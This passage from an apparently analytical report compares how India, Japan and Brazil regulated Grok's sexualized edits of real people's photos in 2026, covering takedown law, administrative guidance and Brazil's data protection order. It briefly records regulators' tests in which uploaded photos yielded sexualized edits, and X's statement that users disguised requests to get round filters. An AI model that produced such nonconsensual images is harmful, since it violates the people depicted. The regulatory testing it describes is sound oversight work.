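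The notice probably caused at least some of the removals. Officials rejected X's first reply partly because it contained no removal figures, and figures appeared a few days later. There is much less evidence that X carried out the technical review. It restricted Grok's image tools on 9 and 14 January, but it did so in other countries too, and several other governments were pressing it by then.

The threat was familiar. Sinha (2026), in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*, wrote that the ministry had used the loss of safe harbour "generously" against platforms and had once sent police officers to deliver notices. Sinha attributed the ministry's milder tone in January partly to the difficulty of confronting American technology companies under the Trump administration. X had reason to take the threat seriously because of the Indian market and its compliance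 officer, but it also had reason to doubt that the ministry would carry out the threat.

There is no known announcement or court ruling that X lost its immunity over Grok, and the ministry does not seem to have declared the matter closed. The last known statements about X's compliance are those officials made on 10 and 11 January. The lack of a formal conclusion is understandable because the ministry had asked for continuing compliance, and its officials said the question of immunity would arise only if someone brought a case.

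### The rules on AI-generated content

Accounts differ on which AI rules were in force in India in January. Sinha wrote that the government had "notified" amendments to the IT Rules in November 2025, which would have made them law. The amendments required platforms to label AI-generated material, with a visible notice covering at least 10% of an image, and to find and remove unlawful AI content on their own initiative.

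That text was only a draft. DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), from an Indian industry body for data protection, states that the ministry put a draft out for public consultation in October 2025 and notified the final rules on 10 February 2026. Lexplosion (2026), a compliance firm, likewise says the February rules brought earlier proposals into force from 20 February. The ministry's letter to X supports this account. In it, Kumar cited the 2021 Rules clause by clause but no rule on labelling or AI-generated content, which would be a strange omission if one had already applied to X.

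In January, India had no binding rule requiring labels on Grok's pictures. X's duties came from the general rules on unlawful content. The ministry overstated one of these, Rule 4(4), by presenting it as an obligation to use automated tools against "obscene, vulgar and indecent content" in general. Under the rule, large platforms need only "endeavour" to use such tools, and only against depictions of rape or child sexual abuse and copies of material they have already removed. It would not cover most pictures of adult women in bikinis.

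The February amendment closed some of these gaps. It introduced the term "synthetically generated information" for material made or altered by AI, and Bar & Bench (2026) reported that existing duties on unlawful information now expressly cover it. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that platforms must attach information about a picture's origin and do more to detect and block unlawful material. The shorter removal times apply to all content, whether or not AI made it, according to *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). SCC Online (2026) reported that platforms must also remind users of the rules more often.

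| Duty | January 2026 | From 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images | No binding rule | Prominent label |
| Remove content after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove intimate or morphed images after a victim's complaint | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Remind users of the rules | At least once a year | At least every three months |

The draft rules came out about two months before the surge in images, so the scandal did not create them, though it may have hurried the government along. Labels would probably help the women in the pictures least, since everyone on the thread could already see that Grok had made the image. Faster removal would help more, although Grok posted its pictures within moments and a woman still had to find them before she could complain. The duty to detect and block unlawful AI material is most relevant to Grok, because a platform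 can act on it before anyone has been harmed.

### X's challenge to takedown orders

When the notice arrived, X was already fighting the Indian government over a related use of section 79. The dispute concerns Sahyog, a government portal that officials use to send removal notices to platforms. According to *Due Diligence over Due Process?* by Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey, X called it a "censorship portal".

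X's argument depends on the difference between two sections of the Information Technology Act. Section 69A lets the government order platforms to block content for reasons such as national security and public order, subject to safeguards in separate rules from 2009. Under section 79(3)(b), a platform loses its immunity if it learns from the authorities that content is unlawful and leaves it up. X argues that section 79(3)(b) only describes when immunity ends and doesn't empower officials to order removals. If it did, officials could avoid the safeguards that apply to section 69A by sending a notice under section 79 instead.

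Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court rejected this in a 351-page judgment on 24 September 2025. According to Live Law's *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice To Centre On X Corp's Appeal* (2026), he ruled that section 79(3)(b), read with the IT Rules, is enough for the authorities to require a removal, and that a platform that refuses risks its safe harbour. He also held that a foreign company cannot rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to Indian citizens. He gave women's dignity as a reason for regulation, the same ground the ministry used over Grok three months later. Supreme Today's *Content Regulation and Takedown Orders* quotes him as writing that social media needs regulating "more so in cases of offences against women".

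X has a fair point about how such notices work in practice. In theory a platform can ignore one and defend the post in court, but it has little reason to risk prosecution for a stranger's post. BOOM's *X Corp Appeals Karnataka HC Again, Cites 91% Compliance Rate* reports that X received 29,118 removal requests from the Indian government in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641. X cited the compliance rate as proof of its good faith, but the rate also suggests that the notices have much of the force of orders.

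A victory for X would only partly weaken the January notice. The ministry would find it harder to use its own letters to make X remove content, but X would still have to exercise due diligence, act on victims' complaints and show that section 79 covers Grok.

X filed its appeal on 14 November 2025, according to *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling* (Plumber, 2025), and the Karnataka High Court admitted it in March 2026. On 10 April the Gujarat High Court, hearing a public-interest case about deepfakes, directed X, Meta, Google and two other companies to join Sahyog, the portal whose legality X was contesting in Karnataka (The Pioneer, *Gujarat HC issues notices to Meta, X, Google over PIL*). X asked the Gujarat court to modify the direction on 14 August, according to Live Law's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

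By then the Karnataka appeal was on hold. The central government had asked the Supreme Court to take over X's case and three similar ones, and on 22 July the judges stayed all four while they considered the request, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The stay did not suspend the 2025 ruling, so the government could keep using the portal. In September the stay was still delaying the related cases in Bombay, as Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* shows. In October the Supreme Court discussed using Sahyog to detect and remove child abuse material, and said it expected "much more" from the portal than it could yet do, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). The remark does not decide X's challenge, but it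 is not encouraging for the company.

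## Japan: a request without a penalty

On 9 January 2026, a week after India's notice, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X's Japanese subsidiary to curb the sexualized images that Grok was making of real people. The Cabinet Office coordinates policy for the prime minister and administers the country's AI law, but it had no power under that law to fine X or block Grok. X had not replied when Kimi Onoda, the minister in charge, discussed the request publicly a week later.

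### Administrative guidance

Japanese agencies often change what companies do by asking them to. This is called administrative guidance, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 defines as a request, recommendation or advice that an agency gives to a particular person or company within its area of responsibility. Following it is voluntary, and officials may not treat a company worse for declining. Officials don't need to show that the company has broken a law, so they can act early and against conduct that may be legal.

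An order, by contrast, binds the company. It needs a statutory basis, the company can challenge it in court, and defying it usually leads to a penalty. A statutory investigation like Ofcom's uses legal powers to collect evidence and can also end in a penalty. In the Reuters story *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, Kaneko described Japan as the latest country to "probe" X, but the Cabinet Office had only sent a request and some questions, without opening a statutory investigation, and X faced no penalty for ignoring them.

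The request probably counted as administrative guidance in this general sense. News reports in January used "guidance" more narrowly, for a possible next step. *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), a Kyodo News story carried by Bernama, reported that the government might issue guidance under the AI law if it saw no improvement. That guidance would have been more formal than the request but no more enforceable.

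### From the first complaints to Onoda's statement

Sexualized deepfakes were already a known problem in Japan. In September 2025, the Cabinet Office reported in *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について* on a study of the AI tools used to make them and the people harmed by them. A nonprofit that supports victims had told officials that it was seeing more cases and that the targets were shifting from celebrities to ordinary people. Cases rose in March and April, probably because people were misusing photographs from school graduation albums. The Cabinet Office expected the problem to grow and promised to consider countermeasures with other ministries.

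The study found that most of these images circulated in closed, members-only communities, and officials admitted that they probably could not see the full extent. Grok's images, by contrast, appeared in public, often directly beneath the victim's own post. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026), published on 4 January, described a series of cases in which people used Grok to sexualize pictures of others. It also reported that X's official account had joined Musk in warning users about illegal content. Five days later, the Cabinet Office directed its request at the company rather than at users.

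The government did not reveal the request until Friday 16 January, when Onoda, the minister for economic security and AI strategy, spoke to reporters after a Cabinet meeting. The Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements and report how it planned to deal with the problem. The office had also sent written questions about how X prevented deepfakes and other images that violated people's privacy, intellectual property or control over their likeness, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide*, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting.

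X had not answered. If the situation did not improve, Onoda said, the government would "promptly examine all possible options, including legal measures". She did not specify the measures, but she may have meant guidance under the AI law, action by another ministry under existing law, or new legislation. A company would worry about some of these much more than others. The Cabinet Office was also trying to coordinate with the Justice Ministry, the National Police Agency and the Communications Ministry, which all had more relevant legal powers. Onoda added that Japan might take similar action against other platforms.

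By then X had announced its restrictions of 14 January, but Onoda said she was concerned that people could still make such images. Her scepticism was reasonable, because X's geoblocking applied only where such images were illegal, and it was not clear that they were illegal in Japan.

### What the AI Promotion Act allows

The Cabinet Office was relying on Japan's AI law, usually called the AI Promotion Act. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025 and it took full effect on 1 September. Article 16, in the English text published as Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), gives the government a procedure for dealing with misuse:

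1. Collect information on how people develop and use AI.
2. Analyse cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights and interests.
3. Consider measures in response.
4. Give guidance, advice or information to companies and others, or take "other necessary measures".

The last phrase is unlikely to authorize a fine or a binding order, despite its broad wording, because those normally need a specific basis in law. The Act contains no penalties and gives officials no power to compel a company to hand over documents. Under Article 7, businesses using AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures, whereas ordinary citizens need only "endeavor" to do so. X may therefore have had a legal duty to cooperate with the Cabinet Office, but nobody could punish it for failing to.

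The government left out penalties because it wanted the law mainly to promote AI. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), gave two reasons for the law: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people were anxious about the technology. The Act was meant to encourage innovation while responding to risks, and to supplement the criminal code and industry-specific laws. Officials expected those laws to deal with most serious harm.

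The day before the Act passed, Toshiko Takeya, a member of parliament, asked whether the bill contained measures to prevent AI-made child abuse material and intimate images. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible at the time, replied that the government would use existing criminal laws first. He said that where those were hard to apply and people's rights were at risk, it would investigate under Article 16 and give guidance or advice. The exchange appears in *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか* on 国会まるごとナビ, an online index of parliamentary debates.

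This arrangement works for harms that criminal law already covers. For other harms, victims can rely on neither a prosecution nor an enforceable order, because the Act offers only voluntary measures in those cases. Criminal law probably did not cover many of Grok's pictures.

### A bikini edit under other Japanese laws

Suppose an adult woman in Osaka posts a photograph of herself in office clothes. Without her consent, a stranger tags Grok and asks it to put her in a bikini, and the Grok account posts the result in the same thread.

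The obscenity offence in Article 175 of the Penal Code is the easiest to rule out. Japanese courts ask whether material needlessly arouses sexual desire, offends an ordinary person's sense of sexual shame and violates accepted sexual morals. Prosecutions usually concern uncensored images of genitals or sexual acts. A bikini picture is far too mild to meet this test, and the woman's lack of consent makes no difference, because the offence protects public morals rather than the person shown.

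Japan's 2014 act on private sexual images, often called the revenge pornography law, sounds like the most suitable law, but it probably doesn't cover AI edits, however revealing they are. It punishes people who publish such images of an identifiable person without consent, and it can cover someone who is only partly undressed if the picture exposes or emphasizes sexual parts of the body. But the act requires that somebody photographed the person in that state, and when AI edits a photo to put a woman in a bikini, nobody has photographed her in one. A 2023 law against secretly filming people's bodies or underwear has the same limit.

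Defamation, the crime of damaging someone's reputation by publicly alleging facts about them, can be committed with a fake image. Since 2020, Japanese courts have convicted people of defamation for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, which could lead viewers to believe that the celebrities had performed in them. The bikini edit is a weaker case because the stranger's request appears above the picture, so viewers can see that it was edited, and being seen in a bikini does little harm to most people's reputations. Ueda (上田) notes in *ディープフェイクと刑事法*, an article on deepfakes and criminal law, that "deepfake" in the narrow sense means a fake made to deceive. Much of what Grok posted was humiliating but deceived no one. The lesser crime of insult might fit better because it requires no factual claim, particularly if the request was degrading. Prosecutors can charge either offence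 only if the woman files a complaint.

She could also ask X to remove the picture. Since April 2025 the Information Distribution Platform Act has required the largest platforms, including X, to accept removal requests, look into them and normally reply within seven days. The platform can still refuse, and the Communications Ministry can act against it only if it neglects this procedure. India's rules, by contrast, already required removal within 24 hours of a victim's complaint.

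Her best claim is probably a civil one. Japanese courts recognize a person's interest in their own likeness, often called portrait rights. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that a magazine had wronged a criminal defendant by printing a courtroom drawing of her in handcuffs. A picture can therefore be unlawful even if viewers know it is not a photograph. An AI edit that puts a woman in a bikini for strangers' amusement seems at least as intrusive as that drawing. But the woman in the edited picture would have to pay for a lawsuit, and probably for a separate procedure to identify the anonymous user, and the picture might already have spread by then.

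None of these laws clearly makes it a crime to create or post the bikini edit. A nude edit would be easier to prosecute, especially one of a child. In August 2026 Tokyo police arrested a man on suspicion of using AI to turn photographs of a 12-year-old girl into nude images and sharing them in an online community open to more than 1,000 people, according to Japan Today's *Man arrested for using AI to create nude images*. News On Japan's *Man Arrested for Allegedly Posting AI-Generated Obscene Images* adds that police also referred an 18-year-old high school student to prosecutors.

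### The case for asking

The gaps in the law are a reason to use guidance. A regulator that can act only on a breach would first have had to establish that bikini edits were illegal. The Cabinet Office could ask X to stop producing them without settling that question, and it did so within about ten days of the surge. Ofcom had a stronger statute, but its investigation was still open in December.

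Japan had also used guidance in 2025, when it asked OpenAI for improvements after its Sora video generator produced clips that closely resembled Japanese anime. Officials hoped that companies would cooperate and fix problems without a long legal fight, and that developers would not avoid Japan for fear of fines. This mattered because the government's stated aim was to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world.

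The Cabinet Office's 2025 study contains some evidence that voluntary action can work. Officials checked about 50 web apps that reportedly made sexual deepfakes and found that only a few still could. Cloud providers had suspended or warned the others for breaking their terms of service. No law on AI required this, although the study does not show that guidance prompted it either. Voluntary enforcement also had limits. The same study found more than 10,000 downloadable programs for generating images and video, some of them able to make sexual deepfakes, with instructions simple enough for schoolchildren to follow.

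X Corp and xAI controlled both Grok's image generator and the network where its pictures appeared, so Grok did not depend on outside companies the way a small web app does.

### The case against

The main objection is that X could ignore the request without legal penalty, and it seems to have done so for at least a week. India also sent only a letter, but that letter threatened X's immunity, and X replied within five days. The two countries differ in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that the threat prompted X's reply, but X had little apparent reason to give the Japanese request priority.

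Administrative guidance tends to work best on companies that will later need an agency's goodwill, such as for a licence or subsidy. X needed neither from the Cabinet Office. The practice is also opaque. The government made its request privately, disclosed it a week later, and does not appear to have published the questions or any answers, so women whose pictures Grok had edited could not tell what it had asked for on their behalf.

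The government's expert panel on AI discussed the Act on 9 April at a meeting that Onoda attended. The Cabinet Office published a summary in *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回） 議事概要* (2026). Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, pointed out that Article 16 depends on companies volunteering information, and said the challenge was to make guidance and advice more effective. He wanted the government to keep improving the Act as binding law. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer, put more emphasis on making full use of the existing Act, and called for officials to use its investigative powers quickly against malicious infringements of rights. Naganuma, another member, argued from industry's side that companies were already making voluntary improvements and that rules should encourage this without adding unnecessary burdens.

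Okada's proposal would be easier to carry out because it needs no new legislation. But faster use of Article 16 would not have solved the problem in January, when the Cabinet Office acted quickly and X did not answer. Ikegai's criticism fits the Grok case better, although the meeting summary does not mention Grok or X.

### What Japan did later in 2026

No later reply from X or guidance to the company under Article 16 appears to have become public. X may have replied privately, since the request was also private. Japan held parliamentary elections in February, which probably left little time for the legal measures Onoda had mentioned.

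The most relevant later work was in civil law. In April the Justice Ministry set up an expert panel on liability for using people's likenesses and voices without permission, and by July the panel had drafted guidelines, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan ministry panel says voices ‘legally protected’ from AI-assisted misuse* (2026). Such guidelines could help the woman in Osaka predict how a court would treat her claim, but she would still have to sue.

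In July, parliament passed new rules on AI-made images, but only for elections. From 1 March 2027, anyone who posts realistic AI-made or AI-altered pictures in election material online must label them, and large platforms must reduce the harm that online information does to fair elections, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *公職選挙法及び特定電気通信による情報の流通によって発生する権利侵害等への対処に関する法律の一部を改正する法律 概要*. The package amended the same platform law that governs removal requests, so parliament could have added duties on sexual deepfakes at the same time. Like the AI Promotion Act, the package has no penalties for non-compliance. *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reported that Japanese media questioned whether the rules would work.

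The Cabinet Office published the government's revised AI strategy, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the same week. The plan acknowledges that possible infringements of portrait rights had drawn public attention over the previous six months, but it does not name Grok in that passage. Officials promised to conduct Article 16 studies in a "more agile manner" and to keep the AI Promotion Act under review. They also planned to expand advice services for people harmed by AI and to help companies set up their own complaint systems. The plan leaves open whether the review will lead to penalties, and it does not propose a specific offence of making or sharing sexualized deepfakes of adults.

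## Brazil: from a call for suspension to an order

Brazil's response to Grok had four parts, which news reports often merged. A member of Congress filed a complaint, a consumer group petitioned for a partial shutdown of Grok, three authorities issued a joint recommendation, and two of those authorities then issued an order. Only the order was binding, and none of the four appears to have demanded the suspension of X itself.

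| Date (2026) | Act | From | Main demand | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 January | Complaint | Erika Hilton, federal deputy | Investigation of X and suspension of Grok | None |
| 12 and 14 January | Petition | Idec, consumer group | Immediate suspension of Grok functions that use real people's data | None |
| 20 January | Joint recommendation | Federal prosecutors, consumer secretariat and data protection agency | Prevention at once, removal procedures within 30 days | Not binding, but refusal can lead to orders, fines or a lawsuit |
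| 11 February | Order | Data protection agency and consumer secretariat | Prevention at once, proof within five business days | Binding, with a threat of fines |

### What Hilton and Idec asked for

Hilton, who belongs to the left-wing party PSOL, reported X and Grok to federal prosecutors and to the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD). She argued that users could have Grok edit any photograph on X, with no effective check on the age or consent of the person shown, and that the abuse was foreseeable. A technical note by the ANPD (2026) lists her five accusations against X:

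- helping users to make and spread sexual images of real people, including children;
- failing to develop effective safeguards;
- disregarding risks that it knew about;
- leaving abusive images in the material it used to train its AI;
- failing to ban users who asked Grok for illegal images.

The fourth accusation is unusual because most governments complained about what Grok did for its users, not how the company had trained it. Neither the recommendation nor the order seems to have addressed the accusation.

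Hilton wanted Grok, not the whole of X, suspended until the authorities had investigated. Santiago (2026), in *X’s Grok should be banned in Brazil over explicit deepfakes, lawmaker says*, reported on 5 January that she wanted the chatbot suspended. Dias (2026), in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*, writes that Hilton, Idec and the governing Workers' Party asked federal prosecutors to investigate Grok and suspend it. The OECD's *Brazilian Lawmaker Files Complaint Against X's Grok AI* (2026) is less clear, because it describes complaints against X and Grok and then refers to "its suspension", which could mean either. The ANPD's summary of Hilton's complaint does not mention a request for suspension, so she may have made that request only to the prosecutors and in public.

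Idec, a consumer protection institute, sent a narrower request to a government committee on children's rights online on 12 January and to the ANPD two days later. In its introduction to AI Forensics' *Grok sem limites*, the Portuguese translation of Bouchaud's study, Idec says it requested the immediate suspension of the Grok functions that use real people's data. Under that request, Grok could have kept answering questions and drawing imaginary people. The headlines of Idec's own press releases left out this limit and announced a request to suspend Grok.

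Idec argued that X had broken consumer law as well as the laws on data protection and children. It published the translation as evidence. The study found that Portuguese was the third most common language in posts that mentioned Grok, after English and Spanish, which suggests why the chatbot mattered in Brazil.

The ANPD also received complaints from Instituto Alana, a children's rights organization, and from the digital policy secretariat in the president's communications office. These complaints may have added urgency, but they did not start the agency's work. Its enforcement staff began testing Grok on 9 January, five days before they recorded Hilton's complaint.

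### The ANPD's tests

ANPD staff tested free versions of Grok from 9 to 16 January, on Grok's own website and on a second site under the Grok Imagine name. They used photographs of a colleague and no images of children, real or synthetic.

The tester first asked for explicit nude images of a particular person without supplying a photograph. Grok generated the images but blurred them and blocked the download. When the tester asked it to remove the blur, Grok answered that it could not make sexual or explicit nude images based on public figures. It also refused to make such images of fictional people.

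The staff then uploaded real photographs of their colleague. This time Grok showed the person in different clothes and in an intimate, sexualized setting. The colleague presumably agreed to the test, but Grok could not verify this.

On this evidence, Grok protected a public figure named in a text request better than an ordinary person in an uploaded photograph. Most of the people pictured in this scandal were probably ordinary users, so they needed the stronger protection. However, the first request was for explicit nudity, while the ANPD describes the edited pictures only as intimate and sexualized, so some of the difference may reflect how explicit the requests were.

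The tests have other limits. The agency did not publish how many attempts the staff made, when they made each one, or which of the two sites edited the photographs. X announced its broader restrictions on 14 January, in the middle of the test period, so the results cannot show whether those restrictions worked. The staff also did not test the public Grok account on X, where most of the trouble had occurred. The tests do show that, at some point after X had limited image generation on the social network to subscribers, someone could still get a sexualized edit of a real person without paying.

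The ANPD had already summoned X's representatives in October 2024 to explain new terms of use that let the company train Grok on users' posts, *Data protection* (Ferreira, 2024) reported. During that inquiry, X told the agency that its safety team rated the general risks as minimal, and described safeguards that covered only text. The agency now contrasted that rating with the flood of sexual images, and suspected that X's risk assessment method was faulty. It also noted that app stores rated the Grok app suitable for children aged 12 and over.

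If anything, the agency understated the scale of the problem. It cited an estimate of one sexual image a minute, although a Brazilian newspaper had reported Genevieve Oh's far higher count on 7 January.

### Why the images broke data protection law

Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018, known as the LGPD, does not mention deepfakes. The ANPD applied it to them in these steps:

1. A synthetic image of an identifiable person is personal data. The law covers any information that relates to such a person, and the information need not be true.
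2. Generating the image is therefore processing of personal data, and the company that does it must follow the law.
3. Processing needs a legal basis. If it involves biometric data, the law treats the result as sensitive and allows only a short list of bases, none of which covers sexualized deepfakes.
4. Publishing a photograph does not permit every later use of it. A new use must be compatible with the purpose for which the person shared the picture, and people do not post ordinary photographs as raw material for sexual images.
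5. X's own rules had banned explicit images made without consent since 2019. Users could reasonably expect that X would not offer a tool for making them, so its conduct also breached the law's duty of good faith.
6. Where the picture shows a child, the processing must serve the child's best interests, which a sexualized image cannot do.

On this reasoning, the picture Grok made from the New Year's Eve photograph of Julie Yukari, the musician in Rio de Janeiro, is her personal data even though it shows something that never happened. Making the picture counted as processing her data, and posting a holiday photograph did not authorize that. She would not have to prove that the picture was obscene, as a prosecutor in India might, or that it damaged her reputation, as she might in Japan. By the same argument, a woman who has never used X is protected if someone else uploads her photograph.

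The third step is the weakest. The LGPD does not define biometric data, a photograph of a face does not obviously qualify, and the agency did not explain how Grok's editing used such data. *The Grok case in Brazil*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggested that the agency's interpretation could have effects well beyond Grok. A broad reading of "biometric" would bring many harmless photo-editing tools under the strict rules for sensitive data. But the argument can hold without this step, because the rules on purpose and compatible use also apply to ordinary personal data.

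A second difficulty is that the agency objected to "sexualized or eroticized" images without defining either word. A nude edit clearly qualifies, and so does a bikini picture that strangers requested to humiliate someone. An edit that puts a woman in gym clothes may qualify, depending on the pose and the request. A regulator can settle such cases one at a time, but a company filtering millions of requests needs a clearer rule.

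The ANPD accepted that the idea for each picture came from a user, but held X responsible for safeguards because X had deliberately built Grok into its platform. The ANPD's staff concluded that the failures were structural. They proposed a new inquiry, separate from the one on training data, and joint action with other authorities. If joint action proved impossible, they wanted the agency to act alone and order X to stop the images immediately.

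### The recommendation of 20 January

Joint action proved possible the same day. The ANPD issued a recommendation with the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF), which can bring civil lawsuits in the public interest as well as criminal cases, and the National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon), part of the Ministry of Justice. It was addressed to X's Brazilian subsidiary, X Brasil. The text by MPF, Senacon and ANPD contains five demands:

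- Prevent Grok, immediately and in every version and payment plan, from generating sexualized images, video or audio of children, or of identifiable adults without their permission.
- Set up procedures, within 30 days at most, to find, review and delete such material still available on X.
- Enforce X's existing rules urgently, permanently suspend the accounts responsible, and report on this every month from the end of February.
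- Give people an accessible way to complain about the misuse of their data, including fake sexual images of themselves.
- Write a data protection impact assessment that states the legal basis for editing people's photographs, the risks, and the risk that remains after safeguards.

Some news reports confused the first two demands and wrote that Brazil had given xAI 30 days to stop Grok from circulating fake sexual content. This made the recommendation sound much more lenient than it was, as if Grok could keep producing the images for another month. Nascimento (2026), in *Brazil recommends X block sexualized content using Grok*, correctly reported that the 30 days applied to the mechanisms for removing content.

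X had until 27 January to confirm that it had met the first demand, accept the others and propose a timetable for them. The authorities warned that they could go to court or use their own powers if X refused. They cited penalties under three laws. The recommendation came closest to threatening X's wider operations by citing one of these, Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, under which a company can face a warning, a fine or a suspension of its data processing in Brazil.

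The three authorities made different legal arguments. Senacon treated Grok as an unsafe product. Brazilian consumer law requires suppliers to prevent harm as well as compensate for it, and protects people injured by a product even if they didn't buy it. The recommendation added that X might be guilty of misleading advertising, since its terms promised users a platform without nonconsensual sexual images while its own chatbot was making them.

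The recommendation also listed crimes that users might have committed. Brazil's children's statute punishes people who alter a picture to make a child appear to take part in a sexual scene. The criminal code covers psychological violence against women and expressly mentions AI-altered images of the victim. Brazilian prosecutors therefore had a more suitable offence for edited images of adult women than Japanese prosecutors did, but would still have to prove emotional harm. Both offences apply mainly to the person who requests or shares a picture, so they did little to make X change Grok.

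Idec thought the recommendation far too weak, likening it to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire" in a statement that Dias quotes. It argued that without a suspension or another precautionary measure, the abuse would continue while the bureaucracy worked.

The view that the ANPD should have issued an order immediately has some merit. Its staff had considered doing so, and the agency had used that power before. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI models on Brazilians' posts or be fined 50,000 reais a day. On the other hand, a recommendation by three authorities was quick to issue and put X on notice under several laws at once. X could no longer plausibly claim ignorance, which would help in any later case. But starting with a recommendation delayed the order by 22 days.

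### X's replies and the order of 11 February

X Brasil had already written to the Ministry of Justice on 19 January. It marked the letter confidential, but the government later published it. The company said it had taken "rapid measures" against "certain inappropriate interactions" with the Grok account and acknowledged that its policies had failed. The ministry's digital rights secretariat treated this as an admission that the service had a design defect.

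X Brasil sent a second letter on 27 January, the deadline. It said the companies had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts after searching for misuse on their own initiative. It maintained that it could not control Grok, because other companies operated it. It also said that users disguised their requests with harmless-looking wording and that the system had trouble telling levels of clothing apart. The company said it had dealt with images of minors first and those of adults later.

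According to the same letter, "comprehensive technical solutions" to stop nonconsensual images of real people took effect worldwide only on 20 January, which implies that the restrictions X had announced six days earlier were incomplete. The Brazilian recommendation came out the same day, but it is unlikely to be the cause, since a global product change would normally take longer than a day to prepare.

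The removal figures are somewhat higher than those Indian officials reported, but it is unclear whether they cover Brazil or the world. If they are global, 730 accounts is very few. Bouchaud's sample alone included images requested by 8,500 users, though not all of those users wanted sexualized pictures of other people.

The prosecutors complained that X "was not transparent about the measures it claims to have taken" and had given information that was generic or unrelated to the Grok incident. Preliminary tests by the authorities indicated that Grok was still producing sexualized content.

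On 11 February the three authorities escalated their demands, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* (2026). The ANPD and Senacon ordered X to take immediate measures to prevent every version of Grok from producing sexualized images of minors and nonconsenting adults, and to document within five business days that the measures worked. The MPF required monthly reports on X's efforts against deepfakes, including the number of posts removed and accounts suspended. All three authorities continued their own investigations.

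The order required X to prevent sexualized deepfakes immediately, as the recommendation had, and gave it five days to supply proof. This deadline was soon misreported, as the 30 days had been. Citizen Digital's *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes* said that X had five days to comply or risk legal action and fines.

The order differed from the earlier recommendation mainly in its legal force. X could decline a recommendation and argue later that it had broken no law, but ignoring the order could itself lead to penalties, including daily fines. The burden of proof had also shifted in practice. In January the authorities had to show that Grok still produced the images, but now X had to give them technical documents and figures they could verify. Luã Cruz of Idec told Dias that tough measures had become "the most viable path".

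### The 2024 suspension of X

X had reason to take Brazilian threats seriously, because the Supreme Court had shut down the network there less than 18 months earlier. The court had ordered X to suspend accounts linked to the attempted coup of 8 January 2023, when supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed government buildings in Brasília. Musk refused, and X then closed its Brazilian office and failed to appoint a legal representative in the country.

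On 30 August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered internet providers to block X throughout Brazil. The court held companies in the same economic group jointly liable and took money from the bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to pay X's fines. X paid the remaining fines, blocked the user accounts as ordered and named a representative. The court restored access on 8 October, after more than five weeks.

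The 2024 episode shows that Brazilian judges can enforce their orders against X and can act against other parts of Musk's business when X does not pay. It is a limited guide to what they would have done about Grok, because the suspension punished open and repeated defiance of a court. In January 2026, X answered the authorities' letters by the deadline, though inadequately, and no court had ordered it to change Grok. The ANPD and Senacon could impose fines themselves, but shutting down X as in 2024 would have required a judge, probably after a lawsuit by the prosecutors.

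The precedent probably also explains why nobody needed to ask for X's suspension. A threat of legal action in Brazil already meant that X might be suspended, and demanding a block on a network that millions of Brazilians used would have reopened a bitter argument about censorship.

### After the order

No fine, lawsuit or formal finding against X over Grok appears to have become public in Brazil by early December 2026. The monthly reports do not seem to have been published either, so outsiders cannot tell whether X delivered them or how the authorities judged its evidence. X may have satisfied the authorities privately, or the investigations may be slow.

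The ANPD is quite likely to be slow. It had become a full regulatory agency only in September 2025, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado*, and was still adapting to its new duties. *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026) reported that 28 cases that could end in penalties, or 78% of the total, were pending when the agency's first president left in November 2026. Those figures suggest that the agency had concluded only about eight such cases in six years.

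The agency can nevertheless impose large penalties. On 25 August the ANPD (2026) announced a fine of 153.7 million reais for TikTok over its handling of children's data, under the same law it had applied to Grok. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, also committed to a compliance plan. The case shows that the agency was willing to punish a large foreign platform, so a lack of legal power cannot explain the absence of a fine for X.

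Brazil also gained a stronger law for protecting children when the Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, which Congress had passed before the scandal, took effect in March 2026. It requires digital services that children are likely to use to include protection against sexual exploitation from the design stage and to keep assessing the risks. Grok's age rating of 12 would make it hard for the company to argue that children were unlikely to use the app. By June the ANPD was enforcing the statute against 18 pornography platforms that received 98% of Brazilian traffic to such sites, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD inicia fiscalização de sites pornográficos para verificar controle de acesso* (2026).

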